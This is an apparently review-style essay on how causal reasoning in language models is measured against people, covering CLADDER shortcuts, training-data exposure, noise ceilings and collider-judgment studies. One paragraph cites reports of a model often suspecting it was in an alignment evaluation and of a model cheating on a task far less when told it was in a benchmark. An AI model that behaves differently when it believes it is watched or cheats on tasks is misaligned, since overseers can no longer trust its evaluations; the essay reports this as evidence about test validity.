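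A high score shows that an agent's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. Dettki calls an agent "normative" if some set of parameters describes its answers well. An agent with a leak of 0.9 and causal strengths of 0.05 could score a perfect 1 while hardly using the causes it had read about. It would put the probability of the effect at 90% with neither cause present and 91% with both.

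To summarise the fitted parameters, Dettki and colleagues subtract the leak from the average causal strength:

background-adjusted causal strength = (m1 + m2)/2 − b.

A high value means that the agent attributes the effect almost entirely to the stated causes. A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.2. An agent with a leak of 0.1 and strengths of 0.3 would also score 0.2, but it would put the chance of the effect with one cause at 37%, compared with B's 65%. Reports should therefore give the leak and the strengths alongside the score.

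Fitted parameters can also reflect habits unrelated to causes. If A used a slider and moved each answer a third of the way towards 50, its answer for the effect with neither cause would rise from 0.10 to 0.23, which would look like a higher leak, and its EA would fall from 0.351 to 0.234. Some of the students' apparent belief in unmentioned causes could therefore come from the slider. Having people type their answers, or giving people and models a choice between the same bets, would help to separate slider habits from causal beliefs.

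Even without such habits, the answers may not determine the parameters precisely. Suppose somebody judges the effect to be 80% likely with one cause present and 95% likely with both. If the causes are equally strong, the only noisy-OR model that fits has a leak of 0.2 and strengths of 0.75. Had the first answer been 85%, the leak would be 0.55 and the strengths 0.67. A change of five points, well within the variation in people's answers, nearly triples the leak. Rehder and Waldmann's questions reduce this problem because they include one about how likely the effect is with neither cause.

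Researchers can test for this problem by simulating agents with known parameters, adding a realistic amount of noise, and seeing whether the fit recovers those parameters. They can also check whether different starting points lead to equally good fits with different parameters. If so, a difference in leak between people and a language model means little, even if both fits are excellent.

The choice of formula also matters. Dettki and colleagues used a logistic formula in their 2025 study because it fitted the students and all four language models better than the noisy-OR did. The later studies use the noisy-OR because its parameters are easier to interpret. That is a sensible reason, but "the leak" is then part of the formula chosen to describe the agents, and a different formula might rank them differently.

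The causal graph may be uncertain too. In the collider studies, the researchers told everybody the graph and assumed it when fitting. When researchers don't supply a graph, prediction questions leave the direction of some arrows undetermined. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, two graphs make the same predictions if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose causes aren't directly connected. A language model could therefore have an arrow the wrong way round and still show no divergence from people on any prediction.

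### People, a calculation or the real system

The *reference standard* is what answers are scored against. It can be human judgments, a formal calculation or the true behaviour of a system, and the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Reference standard | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | Does the language model answer as people do? | People may be wrong, and they disagree |
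| Formal calculation | Does it reason correctly from what it was told? | The question has to fix every number |
| The real system | Would acting on its answers work? | Somebody has to know how the system behaves |

Suppose a prompt sets the leak at 0.1 and the causal strengths at 0.8, and a language model gives A's answers. Its mean absolute error against the formal calculation is 0. People who read the same prompt but allow for a neighbour's hose might give B's answers, which puts the language model 0.147 away from them. If the neighbour does have a hose, and the real lawn behaves as B expects, then the language model is also 0.147 away from the truth and the people are exactly right. Whether the language model is more accurate than people therefore depends on whether their answers are compared with the formal calculation or with the real lawn.

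A formal calculation is the right standard when a question supplies all the numbers, as the 10,000 causal questions in CLADDER do. But Dettki and colleagues point out that solving these questions takes pen and paper and a college course in statistics, so they aren't much use for comparing language models with ordinary people. Rehder and Waldmann gave their students no numbers, which makes the task easier but means there is no correct answer. A formal calculation can then test only whether an agent's answers are consistent with each other.

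Stated numbers can also be ambiguous. Kolvoort and colleagues told people that each variable was present half the time and that a cause produced its effect "75% of the time". They count 80% as the correct probability of the effect when the cause is present, because other causes sometimes produce the effect when the stated cause fails. Someone who took the sentence to mean that 75% of cases with the cause also have the effect would answer 75%, and this reasonable reading would be counted as five points off.

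Advice that somebody will act on should be measured against the real system. A doctor wants to know whether a drug works, not whether other people would have judged it the same way. In most practical cases nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers build systems whose probabilities they know. Marchant and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Kolvoort's group in which people saw 32 examples from a causal system with known strengths and then judged its probabilities. The true values differed from the average human judgments by 0.115 (the square root of the average squared error). When Marchant and colleagues assumed that people gave a 41% chance to the variables being unrelated, the error fell to 0.052, and this version also described 40 of the 43 participants better than the true values did.

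People in that experiment may therefore have reasoned sensibly from doubts about what they had been told. Those doubts still made their answers less accurate, because the causal links were real. Scoring answers against the real system measures this loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the loss came from bad reasoning or from a sensible assumption that happened to be false.

Human judgments are the right standard for a language model that has to predict how people will react, stand in for them in a survey, or explain something in terms they will accept. For other purposes, differing from people isn't a fault in itself. For example, a language model that avoided Markov violations would diverge from the students because it reasoned better than they did.

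### When people disagree with one another

The average answer of a group is itself only an estimate, so even a perfect model of human judgment wouldn't match it exactly. The *noise ceiling* is the best score such a model could expect. It depends on the *reliability* of the average, which is the share of the variation between questions that would remain if a new group of people answered. If one person's answers have reliability r, the average of n people has reliability

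R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

and the highest correlation a model can expect with that average is √R.

Researchers have calculated such ceilings for other kinds of human judgment. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) analyses scores that 80 trained raters gave to people speaking a second language. For fluency, a single rater had a reliability of only 0.371. By the formula, the average of 80 raters has a reliability of 0.979 and a ceiling of 0.99, while the average of ten would have a ceiling of 0.92. The number of raters needed also depends on the task. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected ratings of meaning, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 takes about 14 raters for items judged out of context and 25 to 29 for items judged in context.

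If the only data are from one group, researchers can split the group in half at random many times and measure how well the halves agree. *VIPBench* (2026) did this for judgments of whether two recordings had the same speaker, and found a reliability of 0.705 after correcting for the smaller size of each half. This is the highest R² a model could reach, so the highest possible correlation is √0.705 = 0.84. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the reliability as the ceiling for a correlation without taking the square root, which makes the ceiling too low.

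The language model's answers may also be unreliable, for instance because they change with the wording. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) allows for noise in both sets of answers by using the square root of the product of the two reliabilities as the highest correlation to expect. If reliability is 0.90 for people and 0.80 for the language model, that maximum is 0.85.

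The best language models level off at that figure on the collider questions. Dettki describes it as the apparent upper bound given the variability of human responses. That may be right, but several models stopping at the same score doesn't establish it, because they could share a way of answering that differs from people's, and a better match would then still be possible. Splitting the 48 students into halves would give an estimate of that bound that doesn't depend on any language model. It would not detect the effect of the slider, though, because a bias that all the students share remains in both halves.

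Most individuals also fall far below the ceiling for matching the average. In the speaking study, a single trained rater's ratings correlated with the consensus at about 0.6 on average, compared with a ceiling of 0.99. A program that reached 0.8 would be closer to the consensus than a typical rater, but it might not resemble any individual rater.

A group's average may not describe anyone in it. An average EA of 0.10 could mean that everyone explains away a little, or that two people in seven explain away as strongly as A while the other five don't do it at all. *A quantum probability account of individual differences in causal reasoning* (Mistry, Pothos and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study in which Rehder found two such groups. "Causal" reasoners mostly followed the causal graph, while "associative" reasoners committed more Markov violations and often thought one cause more likely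 because another was present. Rehder needed a mixture of four strategies to describe the average.

Individual answers aren't spread evenly around an average. Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen (2023), in *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments*, report that people avoid the ends of the scale and often answer exactly 50%. If half a group answers 50% and the other half answers 80%, a language model that answers 65% matches the group's average exactly, even though no one in the group gave that answer.

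Averages also discard evidence about how people reason. In the 2024 study, Kolvoort and colleagues compared five explanations of why a person's answers vary, including limited sampling of imagined cases, imprecise movement of the slider and misreading of the question. All five predicted the average answers about equally well, with errors of five or six points. But when the researchers compared them on the full spread of answers, limited sampling was the best explanation for 59% of people, imprecise movement for 28% and misreading for nobody.

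Averaging answers before fitting a model can make people look more coherent than they are. When Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal model to each student separately, its predictions correlated with the student's answers at about 0.77, equivalent to an R² of roughly 0.6. In the later analysis, a single causal model for the students as a group had a leave-one-out R² of 0.937. The two analyses used different formulas, so averaging may not explain the whole difference, but comparing a language model with the group's R² holds it to a higher standard of consistency than most of the students met.

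Showing where a language model falls among individuals would be more informative. Researchers could calculate each student's mean absolute error from the average of the other 47, then do the same for the language model. If the model was further from the average than 46 of the 48 students, it would be an unusual reasoner by human standards, even with a correlation of 0.85. If it fell in the middle, it would diverge from the average about as much as a typical student does.

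## Whether correct answers show causal reasoning

An agent can answer a causal question correctly without using a causal model. It may instead be relying on a *shortcut*, a surface pattern in the test that gives the right answer. Psychologists who study animals faced this problem long before anyone tested language models.

In the *trap-tube task*, an animal uses a stick to push food out of a clear tube with a trap in the middle. If the animal pushes from the wrong end, the food falls into the trap. In the 1990s Visalberghi and Limongelli gave the task to four capuchin monkeys, and one learned to avoid the trap. The researchers then turned the tube over so that the trap was on top and harmless, but she kept avoiding it. She may have been following a rule such as "put the stick in the end further from the food", which she could do without understanding that things fall into holes.

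In *Causal Cognition in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (2007), Penn and Povinelli argued that rules about visible features could explain results like this, and that there was no convincing evidence of other animals reasoning about unobservable causes. But the upside-down tube is a poor test, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. When Silva and colleagues gave the task to human adults in 2005, the adults also avoided the harmless trap.

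A better test changes the problem so that the simple rule fails. Seed and colleagues did this with rooks in 2006. Seven birds solved a tube task with two traps, one of them harmless, but only one bird also solved later versions that shared no visual cue with the original. *The Signature-Testing Approach to Mapping Biological and Artificial Intelligences* (Taylor and colleagues, 2022) recommends studying characteristic errors as well as successes, since two agents with the same score may fail on different problems.

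### How CLADDER makes a question

CLADDER, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a widely used test of formal causal reasoning in language models. It is a program that generates questions, so researchers can always produce new ones that no language model has memorised. The program selects a causal graph, a story that names the variables, and one of ten question types, which together cover Pearl's three levels. It then sets the probabilities, calculates the yes-or-no answer and uses templates to put everything into English.

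A question about Ana's lawn might read: "The sprinkler has a direct effect on the lawn. When the sprinkler is off, the chance of a wet lawn is 46%. When the sprinkler is on, the chance is 89%. Will switching on the sprinkler increase the chance of a wet lawn?" To answer by causal reasoning, we check the graph for anything that affects both the sprinkler and the lawn. There is nothing, so the chance of a wet lawn is the same whether we switch the sprinkler on or find it already on. Switching it on therefore raises the chance from 46% to 89%, and the answer is yes.

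*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut for questions like this, which is to answer yes if the second percentage is higher and the question says "increase". The shortcut ignores the graph, so it would give the wrong answer about the drug described at the start, where people who take it survive more often although giving it to everybody would lower survival. But in CLADDER's questions about average effects, the first two percentages and the word "increase" or "decrease" predict nearly every answer, even though some of these questions list as many as seven percentages.

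Other types of question have simpler patterns. "Collider bias" questions give a correlation between two causes of one effect and ask whether one cause affects the other. The answer is always no, or yes if the question asks whether one cause does *not* affect the other. The program never uses the correlation to work out the answer.

To test how well surface patterns alone could predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a *random forest*, a simple statistical method that combines the votes of many decision trees. They gave it features such as the question's length, its first, second and last percentages, and whether phrases like "more likely" appeared. It answered 87% of the questions correctly, with no information about the causal graph except what these features happened to reveal.

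Small language models can learn to do well too. Clarke and colleagues chose four that had probably not been trained on CLADDER, with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. They scored between 52% and 64% at first, where guessing would give 50%. After fine-tuning on 2,000 published examples, all four scored above 80% on the new questions, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. They improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that the models were learning surface features. Models learning a real method of calculation might also improve together, so the sign is not decisive. But the random forest's score is enough to show that 87% on CLADDER is not by itself evidence of causal reasoning.

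### Deleting what the answer depends on

Clarke and colleagues also deleted information from the questions and gave them to five of the most capable models available. Removing the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They conclude that the models were probably not doing formal causal reasoning, which requires the graph.

The models may instead have filled in the missing graph. A reader of the lawn question already knows that sprinklers affect lawns, and will probably assume there are no other causal links unless the question mentions them. If that assumption matches the deleted graph, the reader can still reason causally and get the right answer. The statements that give the percentages also include the variables' names and often suggest how the variables are connected. Repeating the deletions with nonsense names would make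 it much harder for the models to fill in the graph from what they already know.

Changing the graph while keeping the same data, as Waldmann and Hagmayer did with students, would be a better test than deleting the graph. A language model that answers correctly without a graph may have guessed what the graph was, but one that gives the same answer under both graphs would be ignoring them.

Clarke and colleagues then removed the first percentage, the second, or all the numerical information. No calculation could now give the answer, so they expected accuracy to fall to 50%. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above that. This is harder to explain by calculation alone, but the models could have done it without knowing CLADDER's templates. They had to answer yes or no, and someone forced to guess whether smoking increases the risk of lung disease will say yes. In one of CLADDER's published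 sets, the causal effects run in a consistent direction across all 37 stories with real-world names, so sensible guesses could often be right.

Some questions can also be answered without numbers. In a collider, neither cause affects the other, whatever the probabilities are. An agent that reads this from the graph is reasoning causally, although Clarke and colleagues list this answer among the program's predictable patterns. But collider bias questions make up only about 4% of their set, so answering all of them correctly would account for about two of the 11 to 21 points.

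Deleting a single word sometimes changed GPT-5.2's accuracy dramatically. It answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant words raised this to nearly 100%. An agent that reliably calculated the answer would not be affected this way by such small changes in wording.

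But these were "marginal" questions, which ask about the overall probability of an event. They belong to the lowest of Pearl's levels and involve averaging probabilities, not predicting the effect of an action. GPT-5.2 got 75% of them right when it answered immediately and 99% when it first wrote out a chain of thought, so this fragility may mainly affect immediate answers.

### Whether the models learned the patterns in training

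Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation for high scores is that frontier models saw CLADDER questions in training and learned the patterns. This is plausible, since people have copied the questions into many public collections, and newer models score higher than older ones. The paper also cites a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLADDER-style text without being asked to. But newer models do better on most tasks, and nobody outside the companies can check what was in the training data. The paper therefore shows only that exposure could explain the scores.

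One reason for doubt is that the same model does much better when it writes out its reasoning. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-5.2's score from 76% to 92% and GPT-5.5's from 81% to 95%. Each model's training was the same with and without chain-of-thought, so exposure alone can't explain the improvement. The models may have been using the extra text to calculate.

The errors give another reason, of the kind that Taylor and colleagues recommend looking for. If frontier models relied on the same patterns as the random forest, they should do well and badly on the same types of question. These are the percentages they got right, with chain-of-thought for the GPT models:

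| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an action | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactuals without chance | 48.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All questions | 86.8 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

Two of the three GPT models often got collider bias questions wrong, even though these have the easiest shortcut in CLADDER. This suggests that the two models hadn't thoroughly learned the test's patterns. It also counts against the view that they reason well about causes, since the questions only require knowing that two causes of one effect needn't affect each other. On counterfactual questions where every outcome is certain, the random forest did no better than guessing, while the GPT models answered about nine in ten correctly. The GPT models must have used something that the random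 forest's features don't capture, though it could still be a subtler shortcut.

Clarke and colleagues' main evidence that the high scores don't generalise is *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a separate test of counterfactuals. Its questions use meaningless names, so familiar facts don't help. For instance, a model might be told that Blim causes Trov and Trov causes Snaf, then asked whether Snaf would have occurred without Blim. In nine tests, two of them with chain-of-thought, OpenAI models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing.

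The fine-tuned small models did better, scoring between 59% and 72% on CounterBench after training on 4,000 CLADDER examples, and the random forest scored 79%. Patterns learned from CLADDER therefore help on CounterBench, and frontier models should have benefited too if they had learned them. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models don't seem to use the same features, so their explanation depends on other patterns that nobody has identified.

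The frontier models' scores on CounterBench are uncertain. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and GPT-5.5 scored about 50% with chain-of-thought and 52% without. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.6% for the same model and between 77% and 86% for five others. Different prompts may explain the gap. Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested scored close to chance with plain prompts, but some reached about 90% with step-by-step guidance, compared with 97.75% for two PhD students. Until somebody explains why GPT-5.5's two results differ so much, the lower one is weak evidence that its reasoning doesn't generalise. The higher one isn't strong evidence of causal reasoning either, because it is only five points above the random forest's score.

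On balance, the evidence suggests that a high CLADDER score doesn't establish causal reasoning, but that learned shortcuts don't fully explain the best models' scores. The conjecture about "causal parrots" was hard to refute, but researchers can test whether models learned CLADDER's patterns in training. They could write a new question generator, keep it private, and see whether models still score as well. Clarke and colleagues suggest this test, and recommend comparing every language model with a simple model trained on the same public questions.

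### When a request for advice changes the answer

Questions in tests like CLADDER are obviously about causes. A manager asking for advice may not mention causes, even though good advice depends on them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether language models still point out in such cases that the evidence for a causal claim is weak.

He wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In one, a firm's staff spent 40% less time writing reports after it adopted AI, but the firm had improved its procedures at the same time. In another, companies that used AI agents held fewer meetings, though they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. Each scenario had an academic and a practical version with the same statistics. In the academic version he asked the models to examine the scenario "from the perspective of causal relationships",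 and in the practical version he asked for management advice. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered both versions of each scenario ten times, giving 480 answers.

Another copy of Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which meant naming a specific problem such as a common cause or reversed causation. The percentages of cautious answers were:

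| Model | Academic | Practical | Practical, after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Okumura collected new practical answers and then asked each model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships". The prompt didn't name any particular problem, but the models usually found one. They evidently had the relevant knowledge but left it out of their first answers, which is a failure of performance more than of competence.

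Of the 35 cautious answers to the practical versions, 34 came from the scenario about writing reports, which ended by asking how the company should judge the matter. The other five scenarios asked for things like a proposal or an explanation for a management meeting, and only one of their 200 answers was cautious. The difference in wording may not be the only reason, because Okumura noticed it after seeing the results and only one scenario asked an open question.

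The effect is large, but the academic version also told the models to think about causal relationships, as did the request to reconsider. A fairer comparison would put that instruction in both versions or in neither. All six scenarios had weak evidence, so a language model that automatically warned about common causes would look perfectly cautious. Adding a scenario with a well-run randomised trial would show whether the models warn only when a warning is needed. Without a human baseline, we can't tell whether consultants asked for the same presentation would be any more careful.

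Another limitation is that one of the tested models also scored the answers. Okumura checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for Claude Opus 4.7's practical answers. The scores also measure whether an answer mentions a problem, not whether the problem changes the advice.

Language models may also respond to signs of being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark reduced its rate of cheating on a task from 34% to 7%, though peralice calls the experiment very tentative. A puzzle about Blim and Trov is obviously a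 test, so good answers to it may not predict what the same model does when somebody wants advice.

### Open-ended counterfactuals

Many real counterfactual questions have no single right answer. Asked what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular, one person might reasonably describe slower growth of the mobile internet, and another the success of some other portable device. Wang and colleagues collected 220 questions of this kind about science, history and society, mostly from online forums, and gave them to six language models.

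GPT-5.4 turned each answer into a graph of its claims and judged whether the text clearly supported each causal link. It also scored the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and explaining the main mechanisms. The final score, out of 100, is the average of the graph score and the requirements score. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and GLM-5.1 came last with 52.0.

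The most common fault in weak answers was a causal gap, where the answer jumps to a consequence without explaining how it would happen. It appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Some answers also drifted from the premise, as an answer would if it described a world without smartphones where people still ordered taxis through an app. This affected 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and between 30% and 39% of the other models'.

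These faults matter, but a score of 64.6 doesn't mean that 35% of the reasoning was wrong, because the judge had instructions to reject a link when in doubt and to choose the lower of two possible scores. When people checked the graphs, they accepted only 89% to 92% of the links that GPT-5.4 had extracted, so some apparent gaps came from the scoring method. The score for causal links also doesn't measure whether a link is true, so an answer could score well by clearly explaining a mechanism that doesn't exist.

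The way an answer is written may also strongly affect its score. When the researchers used a prompt designed for causal reasoning, GPT-5.5's score for causal links fell from 73 to 64 on science questions but rose from 57 to 68 on history and society. It is hard to see why the same prompt would make a model understand science less well and history better. The six models also ranked in nearly the same order as on a general index of AI ability, with a correlation of 0.94, so the test may largely measure general ability. Here too, scoring answers written by people would show how demanding the standard is.

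### Controls for a sound test

A test can separate causal reasoning from shortcuts by asking several versions of one question, chosen so that each shortcut gives a wrong answer to at least one. The table shows such versions of the lawn question for two shortcuts: comparing the percentages in the order they appear, and relying on what sprinklers usually do.

| Version of the question | Correct answer | Comparing percentages | General knowledge |
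|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 46% with the sprinkler off, 89% with it on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted information: no percentages, and "can't tell" is allowed | Can't tell | No basis for an answer | Yes |
| Changed wording: the 89% comes before the 46% | Yes | No | Yes |
| New structure: the same percentages, but rain starts the sprinkler and wets the lawn, which the sprinkler doesn't reach | No | Yes | Yes |
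| Contradictory background knowledge: the sprinkler sprays a water repellent, so the figures are 89% off and 46% on | No | No | Yes |

The new structure is the only single change that exposes both shortcuts, but it would still miss an agent that had learned to answer "no" whenever a question mentions rain. Deletion is informative only if the agent is allowed to say that it can't tell. Otherwise, a good guess based on general knowledge looks the same as a learned pattern.

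Existing tests include some of these controls. Jin and colleagues replaced CLADDER's nouns with nonsense words, which made almost no difference to accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 95.2% on the CLADDER questions that contradict common sense, about the same as on ordinary ones, so it wasn't just repeating familiar facts. But a model could also answer many of these questions correctly by comparing the percentages in them, so these controls need to be combined with changes to the graph.

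Scoring the five versions as a set would make guessing much less useful, because random guessing would get all five right about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for a single yes-or-no question. People should answer the same sets, because details can mislead them too, as they did in Studdiford and Lupyan's stories.

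## How people and language models judge probabilities in the same causal situations

Researchers describe the same situation to people and language models and compare their judgments question by question, because tests with right and wrong answers can't show whether a model thinks about causes as people do. The largest comparison uses the collider questions that Rehder and Waldmann published in 2017. Most of the recent language models don't make the mistakes that students typically make on these questions, which is surprising because the models were trained largely on human writing.

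### What the 48 students did

The students, all undergraduates at New York University, learned about two causes of one effect in stories about economics, the weather and sociology. Rehder and Waldmann chose these topics because the students were unlikely to know much about them, and included a short explanation of each causal link. In the sociology story, for example, urbanisation raises social mobility because big cities offer many opportunities. After a test on this material, the students answered the 11 questions in random order. They received no probabilities, so they had to decide for themselves how strong the links were. Their answers didn't differ significantly between the three topics.

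The students rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present, so they were using what they had read. They also explained away, but only weakly. When they knew the effect had occurred, they rated a cause about 10 points lower if the other cause was present than if it was absent. When they knew nothing about the effect, they rated one cause as more likely if the other was present, which is a Markov violation.

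When the effect was absent, the students didn't explain away at all, as the noisy-OR model predicts. On a dry morning, the probability of rain in Ana's causal model is 0.167 whether or not the sprinkler ran. Each cause that was present must have independently failed to produce the effect, so the failure of one gives no information about the other.

### Three explanations for the students' mistakes

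The associative thinking that Rehder found in some people could explain the Markov violations. But someone who thought only associatively would also rate one cause as more likely when the other was present and the effect was known, and on average the students rated it as less likely. Associative thinking can therefore be only part of the explanation.

Unmentioned causes are a second possibility. The earlier calculations showed that they can justify weak explaining away, but they can justify Markov violations only if one of them affects both stated causes.

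The third explanation, the sampling shortcut, accounts for both mistakes. *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (Davis and Rehder, 2020) describes how it might work. Somebody thinking about Ana's lawn would imagine a few nights, starting with one where rain, sprinkler and wet lawn are all present or all absent. They would then imagine that night with one of the three changed. If the new night is at least as probable as the old one, they move to it. If it is less probable, they move to it with a chance equal to its probability divided by the old night's, and otherwise count the old night again.

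Suppose they start with a night when everything is present. Switching the sprinkler off gives a night 0.85 times as probable, so they will usually accept the change. Drying the lawn instead gives a night only 0.04 times as probable, so they will almost always reject it. To judge the chance of rain when the sprinkler is on, they count how many of the imagined nights with the sprinkler on had rain. The table compares the exact answers from Ana's causal model with the pooled answers from many such runs, each with four nights including the first.

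| Probability of rain, given | Exact calculation | Four imagined nights |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on, lawn unknown | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sprinkler off, lawn unknown | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Sprinkler on, lawn wet | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sprinkler off, lawn wet | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Explaining away falls from 0.351 to 0.164, and a large Markov violation appears, although the causal model is the same in both columns. The typical nights are over-represented because the person starts from them and stops before moving far. Longer runs bring the answers closer to the exact ones, and in Davis and Rehder's examples the difference almost disappeared with an average of 32 cases.

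This account fitted people's judgments better than exact calculation did across experiments with more than 1,700 people, which covered judging probabilities, categorising things and choosing interventions. A good fit doesn't show that people imagine cases in this way, but Davis and Rehder found the same biases in the sets of cases that people picked as representative of a causal system. Kolvoort and colleagues later added a step in which people combine the imagined cases with what they already expected, to explain how widely answers vary as well as their average.

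### From four language models to more than 20

In their 2025 study, Dettki and colleagues gave the students' questions to four language models that are now old. The table shows how each agent's belief in one cause changed when the other cause was present. The last column gives the average number of imagined cases with which Davis and Rehder's account best reproduces each agent's answers.

| Agent | Correlation with students | Effect known to be present | Effect unknown | Imagined cases |
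|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | – | Fell slightly | Rose | 3.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | Fell more than the students' | Hardly changed | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | Fell most | Fell slightly | 5.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | Rose | Rose more than the students' | 2.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | Rose | Rose more than the students' | 2.9 |

The two models whose reasoning was most normative, meaning closest to a formal calculation, also matched the students best. This makes Dettki and colleagues' description of a range from human-like to normative slightly misleading. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro made the same kind of mistake as the students, but so strongly that they resembled the students less. Even after a penalty for its extra parameter, the sampling account fit the judgments of every agent except GPT-4o better than exact calculation did. This doesn't mean that language models imagine cases, since the account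 would fit associative answers whatever produced them.

Two later studies tested many more models. In December 2025, Dettki reported that 27 of 30 language models explained away, 24 of them more strongly than the students. Eight showed Markov violations when they answered directly. The 30 models aren't independent, because they seem to include GPT-5 models set to different amounts of reasoning.

The February 2026 study by Dettki and colleagues covered more than 20 models and found the same pattern. Most of the models relied more heavily on the stated causes than the students did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash relied on them almost as much as possible, treating the effect as almost certain with either cause and almost impossible without one. When answering directly, a few models instead expected the effect even without the stated causes. The study also appeared as *Are LLMs Biased Like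 Humans?*, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

The later results differ from those of 2025 mainly because the sample of language models changed. The students and the questions were the same. The change from a logistic formula to the noisy-OR can't explain the difference, because the measures of explaining away and Markov violations come directly from the answers. Two of the first four models failed to explain away, compared with three of the later 30. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had already explained away more strongly than the students, so the newer models continued a pattern from the first study.

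The studies seem to disagree about whether language models used what they knew about economics, the weather and society. In 2025, the fitted strengths of the two causes differed by at least 0.45 for each language model but by 0.12 for the average student, on a scale from −3 to 3. Dettki and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were using outside knowledge. In 2026 they found no significant differences between the three topics. But that test compared the overall distribution of each model's answers in each topic, so it could miss a model that treated urbanisation as a strong cause of mobility and religion as a weak one, if the high and low answers balanced out.

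### Nonsense names, distracting text and written reasoning

Dettki and colleagues tested whether the language models depended on familiar content by replacing the variables' names with random ten-character strings, so that, for example, "high u8jzPde0Ig" causes "weak epfJBd0Kh8". They also added irrelevant text to some prompts, either dummy Latin or sentences from one of the other stories. They used each version with and without a request to reason step by step, which made eight conditions.

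Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight. It can't have been recalling facts about u8jzPde0Ig, so this is good evidence that it was applying general knowledge about two causes of one effect. It could have learned that from textbooks, which describe explaining away at length, but a student could learn it the same way.

Many other models were less stable. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away and made Markov violations more common, though the violations remained rarer than among the students. A single causal model also described the answers less well, especially when a prompt combined irrelevant text with nonsense names. Since no students have answered these versions, the results don't show that language models are more easily distracted than people. Some of the added sentences came straight after a statement about a causal link, where a careful reader might assume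 they mattered.

Chain-of-thought helped the weaker language models most. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlation with the students from 0.34 to 0.845, about the level that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached without it. Each language model was also scored on how well a single causal model predicted its answers. With chain-of-thought, the lowest score rose from 0.277 to 0.692, while the median hardly changed (0.933 to 0.941) and was about level with the students' average.

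Writing out the reasoning (chain-of-thought) didn't always help. It worsened Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violations and slightly weakened explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini, but in many models it strengthened explaining away, which was already stronger than the students'. It can therefore make a model's answers more like people's by one measure and less like them by another.

### Shared answers and shared causal models

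A correlation of 0.85 between the answers of people and language models is not strong evidence that they reason alike, as the lawn example shows. The exact calculator and the person who imagines four nights differ greatly in explaining away, and only the person commits Markov violations, but their answers to all 11 questions have a rank correlation of 0.99. Most of the correlation comes from easy distinctions, such as rating a wet lawn as more likely after rain or rain as less likely after a dry night. An agent can make these distinctions correctly without reasoning the way the students do.

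Since the questions state no probabilities, the students' weak explaining away isn't necessarily a mistake, and explaining away more doesn't make an agent better. A model that judges social mobility almost impossible when both stated causes are absent is following the story closely, but its judgment would be unreliable for real societies, where many other things affect mobility. Dettki and colleagues similarly warn that rule-like reasoning may fail where uncertainty is unavoidable.

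Successfully predicting one group's answers from the other's would show that students and language models share a causal model. Researchers could fit a leak and causal strengths to the students' answers, then use them to predict the probabilities a language model gives, including for interventions that neither group has been asked about. At present this would probably fail for most language models, because their fitted parameters differ from the students'. Both groups use the same causal graph, but only because the instructions supplied it.

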